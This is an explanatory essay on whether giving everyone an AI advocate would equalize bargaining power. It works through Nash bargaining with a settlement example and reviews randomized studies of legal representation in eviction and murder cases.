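# Does giving everyone an AI advocate equalize bargaining power or amplify resource gaps?

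## What is bargaining power, and which parts of it could an AI advocate change?

Bargaining power is one party's ability to get a large share of what a deal is worth to both. A tenant and a landlord each have some in a dispute over a deposit, as do a patient and an insurer in a dispute over a bill. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) lists sources of bargaining power that include how patient each side is, how much it minds risk, what it could get elsewhere, and what it knows that the other side doesn't. In a legal dispute, bargaining power also depends on what a court would order if talks failed and what each side would have to spend to get that order.

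Money helps with most of these, because it pays for lawyers and negotiators and lets a party wait. An AI advocate is an AI system that advises, argues, negotiates or files documents for one person or organization (its principal). It could provide the kind of help that lawyers and negotiators give at very low cost. Some economists, lawyers and AI researchers expect that giving every person a capable advocate would even out disputes and deals that now favor the side with more money. Others expect the better-funded side to buy a stronger advocate, or more of them, and keep its advantage.

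### The proposal

The fullest statement of the hopeful view is *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a 2025 essay by Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote in a personal capacity. Krier describes a "personal advocate", a digital representative that owes its loyalty to one person, learns that person's preferences over many conversations, and deals with other people's agents on their behalf. In one example, the agent of a parent whose child has asthma quotes delivery trucks a price for driving down the street, and each truck's agent decides whether to pay or take another route.

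The word "Coasean" refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbor could settle their conflict by a private deal if bargaining took little money or effort. Usually, though, someone who wants a quieter street has to find out who makes the noise, decide what quiet is worth, haggle, write up the agreement and check that the other side keeps to it. These are transaction costs, the costs of making and enforcing a deal as opposed to the price paid under it. In most everyday conflicts they exceed what the deal would bring, so nobody bargains and a blunt general rule applies instead. Krier expects AI to remove most of this effort. Work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today, he writes, might cost pennies in computing tomorrow.

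Five economists, one of whom works for Amazon, developed the idea more cautiously in *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025). They list the same costs (learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts, monitoring compliance) and point out that an AI agent could do these tasks at very low cost per deal. They expect agents to catch on early in markets where one side deals rarely and the other daily. For example, a family buys a home perhaps once a decade, while the professionals it meets handle sales every week. An agent that draws on millions of past transactions could give every user "the negotiating power of a frequent transactor".

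The idea has also reached a public funder. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, envisions AI agents as "our faithful representatives", which negotiate and verify on people's behalf. (Obadia was among those who commented on Krier's essay.)

AI advocates could make bargaining more efficient without making it more equal. Shahidi and colleagues write that efficiency gains do not determine who benefits, and they leave open the possibility that agents will only move money from one party to another.

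### What "equal" could mean

People who argue about whether AI advocates would equalize bargaining power often have different quantities in mind. Some mean the floor, which is the quality of the worst-off party's representation, and others mean the gap between the two sides' representation. Almost any competent advocate raises the floor for a person who now goes to court alone, but the gap can stay the same or widen. If a tenant goes from no help to a decent AI advocate, and the landlord adds fifty AI advocates to the one lawyer they already had, the tenant is better represented than before but may be further behind the landlord.

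Outcomes are separate from both. Most people think of a settlement as fair when it depends on the merits of the claim rather than the parties' wealth. Two equally matched advocates can still produce an unfair settlement if one of the people they represent cannot afford to wait for a better one.

Krier's case is strongest on the minimum everyone would get. He proposes that governments or charities pay for a basic agent for people who cannot afford one. In a later interview, Justified Posteriors' *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, he said that people would be "still net better off" than with no bargaining agents at all. He was less sure about the gap between people with basic agents and people with better ones. When the interviewer raised the worry that people who pay for better models would bargain harder and take a bigger share, Krier replied that he would expect diminishing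 returns to better models but did not know this empirically.

In both the essay and the interview, he compares AI agents to phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison is a good argument that everyone could have a capable agent, but a weak one that agents would narrow the gap between rich and poor. An advocate's value in a dispute depends partly on how good the opposing advocate is, whereas a phone works just as well when the person at the other end has a more expensive one. Shahidi and colleagues note that copying software costs almost nothing, which should keep prices low, but that prices could rise with the stakes of the transaction if agents perform better with more computing. They too expect the returns from more computing to flatten out eventually.

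### A formula for who gets what

The standard model of bargaining, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, starts from what each party gets if they fail to agree, called its fallback. The surplus is how much more the two together get from a deal than from their fallbacks. In Muthoo's example, Aruna would sell her house for anything above £50,000 and Mohan would pay up to £70,000, so the surplus they are bargaining over is £20,000. If they are equally impatient, they will probably agree on £60,000.

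Nash did not model the haggling. He wrote down properties that any sensible agreement should have and proved that only one agreement has them all. Daughety (1997), in *Settlement*, a survey of economic models of pretrial bargaining, summarizes the properties:

- The result should not depend on the units in which the parties measure their gains.
- The parties should leave no money on the table.
- If they would pick one deal when another is also available, they should never pick that other deal while the first is still on offer.
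- Two parties in identical positions should get the same.

When the payoffs are sums of money, the four together imply that the parties split the surplus equally.

Real parties seldom stand in identical positions, so economists often drop the last requirement and let the shares differ. Each party then has a bargaining weight between 0 and 1, which is its share of the surplus, and the two weights add up to 1. For the party that receives the money:

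**settlement = own fallback + bargaining weight × surplus**

The weight reflects much of what people usually call negotiating skill, along with factors unrelated to it. Rasmusen (2020) finds in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that the more risk-averse party gets the smaller share. Procedure can matter even more. In Daughety's survey, a plaintiff who can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand captures the entire surplus, which is a weight of 1. If the defendant makes the single offer instead, the plaintiff's weight is 0.

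### One claim, worked through

Suppose a consumer claims $10,000 from a firm and has a 60% chance of winning in court, so the expected judgment is $6,000. Going to court would cost the consumer $3,000 and the firm $2,000, and each side pays its own costs. The consumer's fallback is worth $6,000 minus $3,000, or $3,000. The firm expects to lose $6,000 plus $2,000, or $8,000, in court. Any settlement between $3,000 and $8,000 leaves both better off than a trial. The surplus is the $5,000 between those figures, which equals the two sides' combined court costs because those are all they save by settling.

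This example assumes that the consumer's bargaining weight is 0.3, a plausible figure for one inexperienced person facing a company. The settlement is then $3,000 plus 0.3 times $5,000, or $4,500. Each row of the table changes one thing and keeps the changes from the rows above unless otherwise stated.

| What changes | Consumer's fallback | Surplus | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3,000 | $5,000 | $4,500 |
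| Consumer's AI advocate cuts their court cost to $300 | $5,700 | $2,300 | $6,390 |
| Firm's AI advocate cuts its court cost to $200 | $5,700 | $500 | $5,850 |
| Firm's better AI advocate lowers the consumer's chance to 50% | $4,700 | $500 | $4,850 |
| Chance back at 60%, but the consumer needs money now | $3,300 | $2,900 | $4,170 |

The first change is worth $1,890 to the consumer, although the merits of the case are the same, because the firm can no longer count on the consumer wanting to avoid a $3,000 bill. When the firm gets a cheap advocate as well, it wins back $540, because it too has less to fear from a trial. The consumer still keeps most of the gain, and the settlement is now $150 below the expected judgment, compared with $1,500 below it at the start.

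A little algebra shows why. The same formula, rearranged, is:

**settlement = expected judgment − (1 − weight) × own court cost + weight × other side's court cost**

A consumer with a weight of 0.3 gains 70 cents from every dollar off their own cost and loses 30 cents from every dollar off the firm's. As both costs approach zero, the settlement approaches the expected court judgment, whatever the weights are. This is the best theoretical argument that universal AI advocates would equalize bargaining power, and it is a good one. But with these same cost cuts, a claimant whose weight was above 0.6 would end up with less than before, because they had been benefiting from the firm's wish to avoid legal bills.

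Cheap advocacy also makes haggling skill less valuable. Raising the consumer's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 would add $1,000 to the settlement at the starting point, but only $100 once both sides have cheap advocates, because little surplus is left to haggle over.

Each ten percentage points in the chance of winning this claim is worth $1,000, however little the lawyers cost. A well-funded firm therefore has an obvious reason to spend on an advocate that finds better precedents, drafts better briefs or picks apart the consumer's evidence. In the fourth row, such an advocate cuts the consumer's chance of winning from 60% to 50% and the settlement from $5,850 to $4,850. Both camps could cite this row, because the consumer is still $350 better off than with no AI on either side, but $1,540 worse off than when only they had it. If the firm's advocate pushed the chance below 46.5%, the consumer would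 have done better without AI on either side. Much of the disagreement depends on whether better advocates really shift the odds by that much, which is an empirical question.

The effect on the floor can be much bigger for smaller claims. Suppose the same consumer, with the same odds, claims only $4,000. The expected judgment is $2,400 and going to court costs $3,000, so suing would lose money, and the firm, knowing this, can offer nothing. As Daughety explains, most settlement models avoid this problem by assuming that the plaintiff's expected award exceeds the cost of getting it. With a $300 advocate, the threat to sue becomes credible. Even if the firm also has a cheap advocate, the formula now gives a settlement of $2,250 instead of nothing. Shahidi and colleagues argue more generally that agents will make possible undertakings that people would not otherwise have attempted.

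The formula lets every dollar of fallback influence the deal, which Muthoo argues is often wrong. On this view, an outside option helps only when it beats what the party would get anyway. If Mohan is already offering Aruna £60,000, a £59,000 offer from another buyer gains her nothing. The consumer would get nothing without the threat of court, so the firm need only match what court is worth to the consumer. This is the same result as giving the consumer a weight of 0 in the formula. The settlement then rises from $3,000 to $5,700 when the consumer's cost falls, and the firm's own savings don't affect it. The size of the effects therefore depends on which account of bargaining is right, but cheaper litigation helps this consumer under either one.

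### What an advocate can and cannot supply

An AI advocate can plausibly affect the first four rows of the table, which involve the cost of fighting and the quality of the argument. It can also affect how much information a person has. A consumer who doesn't know what similar claims settle for may gladly accept $3,500, and an advocate with access to past outcomes can prevent that.

An advocate may still lack facts that only the other side has. Daughety gives the example of an inventor, Pat, who sues a company for copying a tool. The company knows how much profit it made from the tool and is experienced in what he calls creative accounting. Pat's advocate could know the law perfectly and still not know that profit, the number that matters most, unless a court makes the company hand over its books. In models with this kind of private information, some cases go to trial even though both sides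 would save money by settling, an outcome the simple formula rules out.

The last row of the table keeps the same two advocates but assumes the consumer needs money now, for rent, say. A judgment that arrives in a year or two is then worth only 60% of its face value to them, so the expected $6,000 counts as $3,600 and their fallback drops to $3,300. The firm is in no hurry and still values the judgment at the full $6,000. The settlement falls to $4,170, which is $1,680 less than if the consumer could wait.

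The AI does help this person. Without it, a consumer in the same hurry would have settled for $2,820. But a patient consumer got $4,500 at the starting point, which is again $1,680 more. In this model, an AI advocate raises the poor consumer's settlement and the comfortable one's by the same amount, so the penalty for needing money quickly is exactly the same before and after everyone gets one.

Muthoo concludes that poverty weakens a party's bargaining position by making it more eager to strike a deal, and that wealth cannot easily be changed. In his example of trade talks between a rich country and a poor one, both gain from the agreement, but the rich country gains more, so the inequality between them grows.

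Some of what looks like impatience in bargaining is reluctance to haggle, and an AI advocate could do the haggling instead. Shahidi and colleagues note that people want to finish negotiations quickly because their time and attention are scarce, while an AI agent is limited by computing. It can start early, run many negotiations at once and continue for longer. They imagine an agent that begins bargaining over a summer rental a year and a half ahead. This might remove most of the pressure to settle for a busy person with savings. But someone whose rent is due on Friday needs money soon, so a loan would help them more than a better negotiator. Muthoo's comparison is a union that builds up a strike fund before wage talks, which strengthens the union however well its officials negotiate.

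An advocate has a similarly limited effect on risk. It can tell its principal that the odds of winning are 60%, which may calm someone who feared they were 30%, but it can't make losing hurt less. A household that couldn't absorb a defeat in court will reasonably accept a smaller settlement to avoid the gamble, while a firm with thousands of such disputes can value each one at its average outcome.

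An AI advocate may find alternatives that give its principal a stronger fallback, such as a better job, a cheaper apartment or a second buyer, but only if they exist. Muthoo describes governments that wanted married women in poor countries to get a better deal within their marriages. Paid work and education had some success, and gave the women a credible life outside the marriage.

An advocate also has to be able to reach the alternatives. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a published comment on the chapter by Shahidi and colleagues, Rothschild warns that large platforms could restrict which agents may communicate inside their systems. The platforms would then keep capturing a disproportionate share of the surplus, however capable the customer's agent was.

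### Who holds the rights to begin with

Every figure in the consumer's example depends on a legal entitlement. The claim is worth $10,000 because the law allows a consumer to recover that much. If the terms of sale had validly capped damages at $2,000, the settlement would be $1,050 instead of $5,850, assuming cheap AI advocates on both sides and the same 60% chance of winning. That difference is much larger than any in the table. A good advocate might have spotted the cap before the purchase, but this gives the buyer little to bargain with if every seller in the market uses the same cap.

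Divorcing couples can often settle their affairs between themselves, and in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979) described the law's main function as providing the framework within which they do so. If what a judge would award changes, the deals that couples strike privately should change too.

Krier concedes the point. He writes that agents can bargain from any starting allocation of rights, but "What does change is who ends up richer". Suppose two neighbors have equally good advocates. Quiet on a Saturday night is worth $80 to the first, and a party is worth $50 to the second. If the law gives a right to quiet, there is no party and no money changes hands. If the law gives a right to make noise, the first neighbor pays the second something between $50 and $80, say $65, to call it off. The party doesn't happen in either case, but the law determines whether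 the second neighbor gets the $65.

If the neighbor who wants quiet has only $30 to spare, the party goes ahead, even though they want quiet just as badly. Krier's own example is a poor farmer who needs cash now and so sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory. He adds that people tend to demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it, so rights tend to stay with whoever gets them first, even when there are no transaction costs.

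Krier proposes starting from the rights that courts and legislatures have already established and changing them through democratic politics. In the interview he called the assignment of property rights "deeply political" and suggested keeping an existing 11 p.m. noise curfew as the line, so that whoever wants quiet pays before 11 and whoever wants the party pays after. That is workable for noise, but for leases, employment contracts and insurance policies, it means starting from terms that the landlord, employer or insurer has usually drafted. The essay relies on politics to correct unfair starting points, though Krier describes the political system as slow and captured. He hopes that AI agents will improve it too.

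## Does a lawyer help people who would otherwise have none?

A legal right does little for someone who doesn't know about it or misses the hearing. Much of the hopeful case for AI advocates therefore rests on the claim that people without an advocate do better once they get one. Researchers can test this claim without using AI.

Comparing people who hire lawyers with people who don't is a poor way to measure how much lawyers help. Tenants with strong cases may find it easier to get a lawyer, which would make lawyers look more useful than they are, while tenants in the worst trouble may look hardest for one, which would have the opposite effect. If a lottery decides who is offered a lawyer, those who get the offer and those who don't should have equally good cases on average, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the offer.

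Most of these lotteries took place in American eviction courts, where landlords usually have a lawyer and tenants don't. In New York in 1993, by one estimate, 98% of landlords had a lawyer and 12% of tenants did. Giving tenants free lawyers in such a court both improves the minimum level of help people get and narrows the gap between the two sides.

### An offer of help and its use

*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) reported the first randomized trial in New York City's housing court. In 1993 and 1994, a paralegal approached people waiting in line at the Manhattan court to answer claims for unpaid rent. Those who were poor, had no lawyer and wanted one met a legal aid attorney, who checked that they faced eviction and could benefit from help. The attorney then opened a numbered envelope, which determined whether the tenant got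 a volunteer lawyer or went back to the same place in line. The study followed 134 tenants in each group.

In the headline result, 22% of tenants with a lawyer had a final judgment against them, compared with 51% of tenants without one. These figures seem to group tenants by whether they ended up with a lawyer, rather than by what their envelope assigned them. Only 56% of the tenants assigned a lawyer got one. The project had initially marked some cases as needing only advice or a paralegal, and then handled those cases inconsistently. Of the tenants not assigned a lawyer, 4% found one on their own. Grouped by envelope, the judgment rates were 32% for tenants assigned a lawyer and 52% for the rest.

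The 20-point difference between those rates is the effect of being offered a lawyer. The effect of having one should be larger, because almost half of the tenants who received an offer did not get a lawyer through it. If the offer mattered only through the lawyer it led to, dividing the 20 points by the 52-point difference in representation gives an effect of about 38 points. A city deciding whether to fund a program needs the 20-point figure, since some people will never take up the offer, while the 38-point figure is more relevant to a tenant deciding whether to accept a lawyer.

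Greiner and Pattanayak also distinguished between being offered a lawyer and having one, in a 2012 article on an experiment with people who had lost a claim for unemployment benefits. In *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, Cassidy and Currie (2022) report that representation in that experiment had no effect on the chance of success and delayed the decision. An offer of a lawyer may make no difference because the lawyers added little, or because too few people gained a lawyer through the offer. In the second case, a lawyer could still help someone who would otherwise go alone.

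Some of what the New York lawyers achieved may have required little legal skill. About 28% of tenants in the comparison group defaulted or failed to appear, compared with 16% of those assigned a lawyer, and a tenant who doesn't appear can lose automatically. Most of the lawyers were also new to housing law. They came from 17 firms, and legal aid staff helped them plan each case while a paralegal worked on the client's welfare benefits.

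Cases with an assigned lawyer took about 111 days, compared with 82 for the others. But only 13% of the cases with an assigned lawyer led to motions after the judgment, compared with 29% of the others, perhaps because lawyers got agreements that tenants could keep to. The court assigned all the cases to three judges known for being fair and willing to help people without lawyers, so a lawyer might have made more difference in front of less patient judges.

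### Full representation against limited help

An AI that explains the law and drafts documents provides help similar to the limited help many legal aid offices already give. Two trials in Massachusetts compared that limited help with full representation by a lawyer and got conflicting results.

Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012), in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs*, studied 184 Housing Court cases in which tenants or former homeowners faced eviction. They were randomly assigned to receive either an offer of full representation from a legal aid attorney or limited help and a referral to a "lawyer for the day" program, in which an attorney assists people at the courthouse on the day of their hearing. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in who kept their homes, in the money at stake or in the burden on the court.

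Greiner and the same two colleagues ran a second trial in a District Court, which handles many kinds of medium-sized claims. They compared full representation with instructional sessions and help filling in forms. About two thirds of the people offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one third of the others. The sample was only 129 cases, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

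The research network J-PAL summarizes the researchers' explanations for the Housing Court result. The limited help there may have been very good. The court also sent the parties to mediation, where a housing specialist took an active and forceful role, and the judge encouraged people to settle, so the attorneys had less room to influence the outcome. The attorneys in the two courts may also have litigated in different styles.

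These explanations are plausible, but two trials can't show which of them is right. The Housing Court trial, with 184 cases, was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit. It could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points in the share of people who kept their homes. Its result is good evidence against an effect as large as the one in the District Court, but only weak evidence that full representation adds nothing.

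### Memphis: lawyers with and without rental aid

The largest trial took place in Memphis, Tennessee, where 91% of landlords and 5% of tenants have lawyers in eviction cases. *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) compared 307 tenants randomly selected for an offer of a free lawyer with 833 who got only an email with basic information about their rights. The average participant had a monthly income of about $1,400 and paid more than $900 of it in rent.

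Tennessee law gives these tenants few defenses. A landlord can file for eviction over any amount of unpaid rent. A tenant who withheld rent because of a problem such as a broken heater can raise that problem in court only if they notified the landlord beforehand. It was therefore unclear whether even an excellent lawyer could help much.

In the full sample, though, lawyers did a lot. Without an offer, 61% of tenants had an eviction judgment against them within 180 days. Having a lawyer cut this by 22.5 percentage points. It also reduced the average amount that courts ordered tenants to pay by $1,196, about half, and raised the share of cases that the parties settled or the landlord dropped by 17 points, from 32%. (As in New York, the effect of an offer was smaller, at 14 points, because many tenants who won the lottery never got a lawyer from the program.)

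A $100 million pandemic program that paid tenants' overdue rent ended halfway through the trial. Until then, a lawyer could tell a landlord that the county would pay what the tenant owed, usually plus a month of future rent, if the landlord dropped the case. The table shows the estimated effect of having a lawyer before and after the program ended.

| Outcome | With rental aid (2022) | Without rental aid (2023) |
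|---|---|---|
| Eviction judgment within 30 days | −39 points | −19 points |
| Eviction judgment within 180 days | −37 points | −8 points* |
| Case settled or dropped within 180 days | +26 points | +9 points* |
| Amount owed in judgment | −$1,795 | −$639* |
| Request to postpone the case within 180 days | +33 points | +38 points |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

After the aid ended, lawyers still delayed evictions by about three weeks on average, but there is no clear evidence that they prevented evictions. The 2023 estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a reduction of as much as 21 points. There is stronger evidence that lawyers became less effective, since their effect on judgments fell by 29 points between the two periods, which is three times the standard error.

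Caspi and Rafkin gave newer figures from their study, then still a working paper, in Proof Over Precedent's *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026), a podcast interview hosted by Greiner. While rental aid was available, 63% of tenants who weren't offered a lawyer had a judgment against them within 180 days, compared with 20% of those with a lawyer. After the aid ended, they found no detectable difference between the two groups at 180 days.

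The lottery determined who got a lawyer, but not when the rental aid ended, so something else might have changed at the same time. Caspi and Rafkin checked and found no other important change in Memphis evictions around that date. They also found that an offer of a lawyer raised the chance of receiving rental aid by 24 percentage points. When they adjusted for who had received the aid, the difference between the two periods shrank by 65% to 72% in the 2024 draft, and by about half according to Rafkin's more recent account. Rental aid was probably the main reason for the drop, but a good part of the drop remains unexplained.

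### What the lawyers changed

Caspi and Rafkin use the Nash model of bargaining to work out how the lawyers helped. In this model, a landlord and tenant settle whenever a deal can leave both better off, and their bargaining weights affect only how they split the gain. If lawyers had only made tenants better at haggling, tenants would have got better terms, but just as many cases would have ended in a judgment. Since fewer did, the lawyers must have changed how well at least one side would do without a deal.

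A lawyer can worsen the landlord's fallback by dragging out the court case, or improve the tenant's by finding money. Court records alone can't show which happened, but the end of rental aid helps to separate the two. Lawyers requested about as many postponements after the aid program closed as before, so landlords still faced delays, yet most of the effect on judgments was gone. Caspi and Rafkin conclude that lawyers were most effective when they could connect tenants to money.

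They also surveyed tenants about deals made outside court and found no detectable effect of lawyers on whether tenants tried to bargain or paid their landlords anything. This fits the idea that haggling skill mattered little. But only 39% of tenants responded, and those who had lost in court were less likely to respond, so the survey is inconclusive.

Money could matter so much because it can determine whether a deal is possible at all. Suppose evicting a tenant and finding a new one is worth $1,500 to a landlord, so she would need at least that much to drop the case and let the tenant stay. No negotiator can make a deal if the tenant can raise only $500, but almost any negotiator could if the county offered the landlord $4,000 to drop the case.

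In this example the aid is part of the deal, whereas Caspi and Rafkin treat it as an improvement in the tenant's fallback. Their description is a little odd, because in their equations a better fallback for the tenant reduces the surplus and makes a settlement less likely. The argument that better haggling alone can't explain the fall in judgments holds either way.

This reasoning assumes that people settle whenever both would gain. But real landlords and tenants may distrust each other or misjudge what a court will do. Caspi said in the podcast that lawyers helped convince landlords that the money was really coming. A lawyer who does this can save a deal without changing what either side would get if it fell through.

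If tenants mostly need money, a lawyer may be an expensive way of getting it to them. Brodie and Bowman (2023) argue that rental assistance could resolve most eviction cases and that advocates without law degrees could help tenants obtain it. Lawyers could then focus on cases with disputed facts or new questions of law. However, Caspi and Rafkin cite two studies in which pandemic rental aid alone had only small effects on evictions. Tenants seem to have needed both the money and someone who could use it to get the case dropped.

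It is still unclear whether that person has to be a lawyer. The Memphis program also offered some tenants a counselor, a social worker or law student who coached them but didn't go to court or talk to landlords. Caspi said in the interview that this kind of help was not enough. But the test was weak, because most of these tenants heard from a counselor long after their cases had ended.

The lawyers' specialist knowledge seems to have made only a modest difference. Two worked full time for the housing nonprofit that ran the program, while 14 outside lawyers came from fields such as estate planning and personal injury and had only brief training in evictions. The specialists' clients had somewhat fewer judgments against them, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

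Tenants may also have reasons to want a lawyer who can't stop the eviction. After the rental aid ended, Caspi and Rafkin offered 227 applicants a series of choices between a lawyer and various sums of cash, and carried out some of those choices. On average, applicants valued a lawyer at $691, at least twice what one cost the program, and 42% preferred a lawyer to $1,000. When asked what they expected a lawyer to do, 63% said reduce their stress, 56% said help them negotiate, and only 39% said beat the landlord in court. Some overestimated the lawyers' effect on judgments, but correcting for this lowered the average value only slightly. One tenant who used a wheelchair told the researchers that he knew he would have to leave, but that the delay gave him time to find an accessible apartment and avoid homelessness.

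### Programs for whole cities

Trials don't show whether lawyers would help as much in a program for everyone. In 2017, New York became the first US city to promise free lawyers to tenants on a large scale. Households with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line get full representation, and others get a single consultation. The city added a few zip codes each year, so Cassidy and Currie could use court records from 2016 to 2019 to compare cases in the same zip code before and after the program began there.

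Tenants who gained a lawyer did much better in a study of 727,703 cases, Smart Cities Dive reported. They were 62% less likely to have a judgment giving the landlord possession and 72% less likely to have an eviction warrant issued against them. Judgments for back rent and other debts fell by 85%. The effects were larger in poorer areas and those with more noncitizens.

This is not a randomized trial, and it assumes that nothing else improved tenants' chances in those zip codes at the same time. But the sample is enormous, and the results agree with those of the earlier New York trial. (They say nothing about the cost to other tenants. Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections*, found that the program raised listed rents by $22 to $38 a month.)

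Cassidy and Currie's description of the court suggests how the lawyers helped. Cases can require several appearances, and a tenant who misses one may lose by default, but a lawyer can keep appearing on the tenant's behalf. Most judgments record a settlement. Tenants without lawyers usually settle in a hurried talk with the landlord's attorney in a courthouse corridor, while those with lawyers are less likely to agree to the landlord's demands on the spot. New York tenants also have defenses that Tennessee law doesn't offer, such as claiming that the landlord has overcharged for the apartment.

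*Investigating the Impact of Kansas City's Tenant Right to Counsel Program* (Wang, McMurtry and Han, 2026) compared the city's eviction cases with those in neighboring municipalities before and after free lawyers became available. The program reduced both default judgments and eviction judgments, but the organizations providing the lawyers didn't have enough staff to meet demand. With shortages like this, a promise of representation doesn't guarantee that a tenant gets a lawyer. *No Right to Counsel* counts 25 US jurisdictions that have now made tenants this promise.

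### When representation helps

The studies suggest that a lawyer often helps a person who would otherwise have none, sometimes enormously, but they don't support a single figure for how much. Caspi and Rafkin also describe a California trial that found almost no effect on whether courts gave landlords possession. That result is hard to interpret because the evaluators left out tenants who had declined an offered lawyer and tenants who had found one without an offer, which undid the random assignment.

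Rafkin thinks that rental aid explains much of the disagreement between studies. The lawyers in the first New York trial could also get emergency rent money for their clients, long before the pandemic. When he and Caspi combined the available studies, the presence of such aid accounted for a little over half of the variation in results. But there are only a handful of studies, and they differ in many other ways, so his explanation is still only a promising hypothesis.

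A broader version of the hypothesis is that an advocate needs something to use on the client's behalf, such as money or a good legal defense. Greiner suggested in the interview that giving tenants more defenses might help in some of the same ways as rental aid. A lawyer also adds less where the court already helps people who come without one, as may have happened in the Massachusetts Housing Court. Representation probably makes the most difference for tenants who would otherwise miss a hearing or sign whatever the landlord's attorney gave them.

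### How far this carries over to AI

An AI advocate could do much of the Memphis lawyers' work well. It could explain a summons within minutes of its arrival, remind the tenant of the hearing, draft a request for a postponement, prepare an application for rental aid, and check for defenses that a busy attorney might miss. Since outside lawyers with brief training did almost as well as the specialists, the knowledge these cases require doesn't seem especially rare, and an AI could supply it to everyone at once. That would get around the staff shortage in Kansas City.

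There is also some evidence that the helper doesn't need a law degree. County Health Rankings' *Legal support for tenants in eviction proceedings* cites a pilot study of New York's Court Navigators, who are trained and supervised but don't have full legal training. The study suggests that they can reduce evictions among tenants who have no lawyer.

The District Court trial suggests that good advice may not be enough. People in the comparison group got instruction and help with forms, but lost their homes about twice as often as people offered full representation. Today's AI can do far more than those sessions did, such as answer questions at any hour, read the lease and revise a filing as the case changes. But if it can't speak in court or negotiate in the corridor, the tenant still has to do those things, and they may matter most. The Housing Court result is more encouraging, because limited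 help that included a lawyer on the day of the hearing did about as well there as full representation.

An AI advocate may also have less influence on the other side. A landlord may believe a local attorney who promises that a check is on its way, but doubt the same message from software. The landlord might believe the AI if it can show proof that the county has approved the payment. The comfort tenants wanted from a lawyer may be harder to reproduce. In Memphis, tenants who showed more trust in the program's lawyers in an experimental game with real money also placed a higher value on having one, but this doesn't show how much they would trust an AI.

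Neither a human nor an AI advocate can get tenants rental aid when none is available. If every tenant in Memphis had had an excellent AI advocate in 2023, the trial suggests that most of those facing eviction would have gained a few weeks and some peace of mind but still had a judgment against them. If the aid had still been available, many more might have kept their homes, at least until the fund ran out. A lottery for a few hundred tenants doesn't show what happens when thousands of well-advised tenants apply for the same money.

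The trials also changed only one side of the dispute. Landlords already had lawyers, and they had little reason to spend more because a few hundred tenants had been given lawyers by lottery. The results are therefore good evidence of what happens when a person with no advocate gets one and the opponent's representation stays the same. But if AI advocates become available to everyone, landlords will have them too.

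## When both sides have a lawyer, how much does the better one win?

If every landlord and tenant has an AI advocate, nobody will have to face a professional alone, but one side's advocate may still be better than the other's. The closest human parallel is criminal court. In the United States, the prosecution always has a lawyer, and a defendant who could go to prison and can't afford a lawyer gets one at public expense. These defense lawyers vary widely in skill and in how much time and money they can spend on each case.

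A lawyer's win rate is a poor guide to skill, because lawyers and clients choose each other. Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, point out that a graduate of a top law school could have a better record than a rival and still be the worse lawyer, if she took only clients with strong defenses. Adjusting for the recorded facts of each case helps only a little, since court records omit much, such as how convincing the witnesses were. But some courts and defender offices assign cases by rotation, which makes lawyers' results comparable, just as the eviction lotteries made tenants' results comparable.

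### Murder cases in Philadelphia

From April 1993, Philadelphia gave every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to the Defender Association, a nonprofit public defender's office. The other four got private lawyers, whom judges chose and the county paid. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, compared the results for 3,157 defendants in cases from 1994 to 2005. (Anderson had worked for the Defender Association, but a clerk's logbook determined who got which kind of lawyer.)

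Many defendants later changed lawyers. Some families raised the money to hire their own, and the Defender Association had to withdraw if it had once represented an important witness. Only 59% of the defendants assigned to the Association kept its lawyers, while 16% of the others ended up with one. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared defendants by their original assignment and scaled up the difference to account for the switching. One can make a similar adjustment for the New York tenants who never got the lawyer they were offered.

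Of the defendants assigned a private lawyer, 26% got a life sentence, compared with 20% of those assigned a public defender. After scaling up this gap and adjusting for case details, Anderson and Heaton estimate that having a public defender cut the chance of a life sentence by 16 percentage points, or 62%, and the expected time in prison by 2.6 years, or 24%. They also report a 19% fall in murder convictions, but this is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes they tested. About 80% of defendants in each group were found guilty of something.

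The older method of comparing lawyers, which adjusts only for the recorded facts, would have missed most of this. When Anderson and Heaton used that method and ignored the rotation, the estimated effect on life sentences shrank to less than 5 points and the effect on murder convictions disappeared.

The public defenders' clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty to at least some charges. Anderson and Heaton think the defenders persuaded more clients to avoid a life sentence by accepting a deal on a lesser charge. If so, much of the advantage came from judging which cases to settle and getting the client to agree. Interviewees said the public defenders spent much more time building trust with defendants, while one private lawyer considered time with the client "highly overrated".

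The private lawyer also had little financial reason to spend time preparing. Private lawyers got a flat $1,333 to prepare a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. They earned more by going to trial, but nothing extra for preparing well. If two of them had put in the hours that defense teams average in federal death penalty trials, they would have earned about $2 an hour.

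The Defender Association assigned two salaried lawyers to every murder case, along with investigators and specialists who searched the defendant's background for reasons to be lenient. It also had its own budget for expert witnesses. Most private lawyers ran one-person offices and had to ask a judge for money to hire an investigator or expert, and judges sometimes refused.

Some of the 20 lawyers and judges whom Anderson and Heaton interviewed thought that the private lawyers were at least as good in court as the public defenders. This suggests that most of the gap came from differences in time, money and teamwork. But low fees drove many respected lawyers away from these cases, so pay caused some of the gap in talent, and we can't tell from interviews how much each factor contributed.

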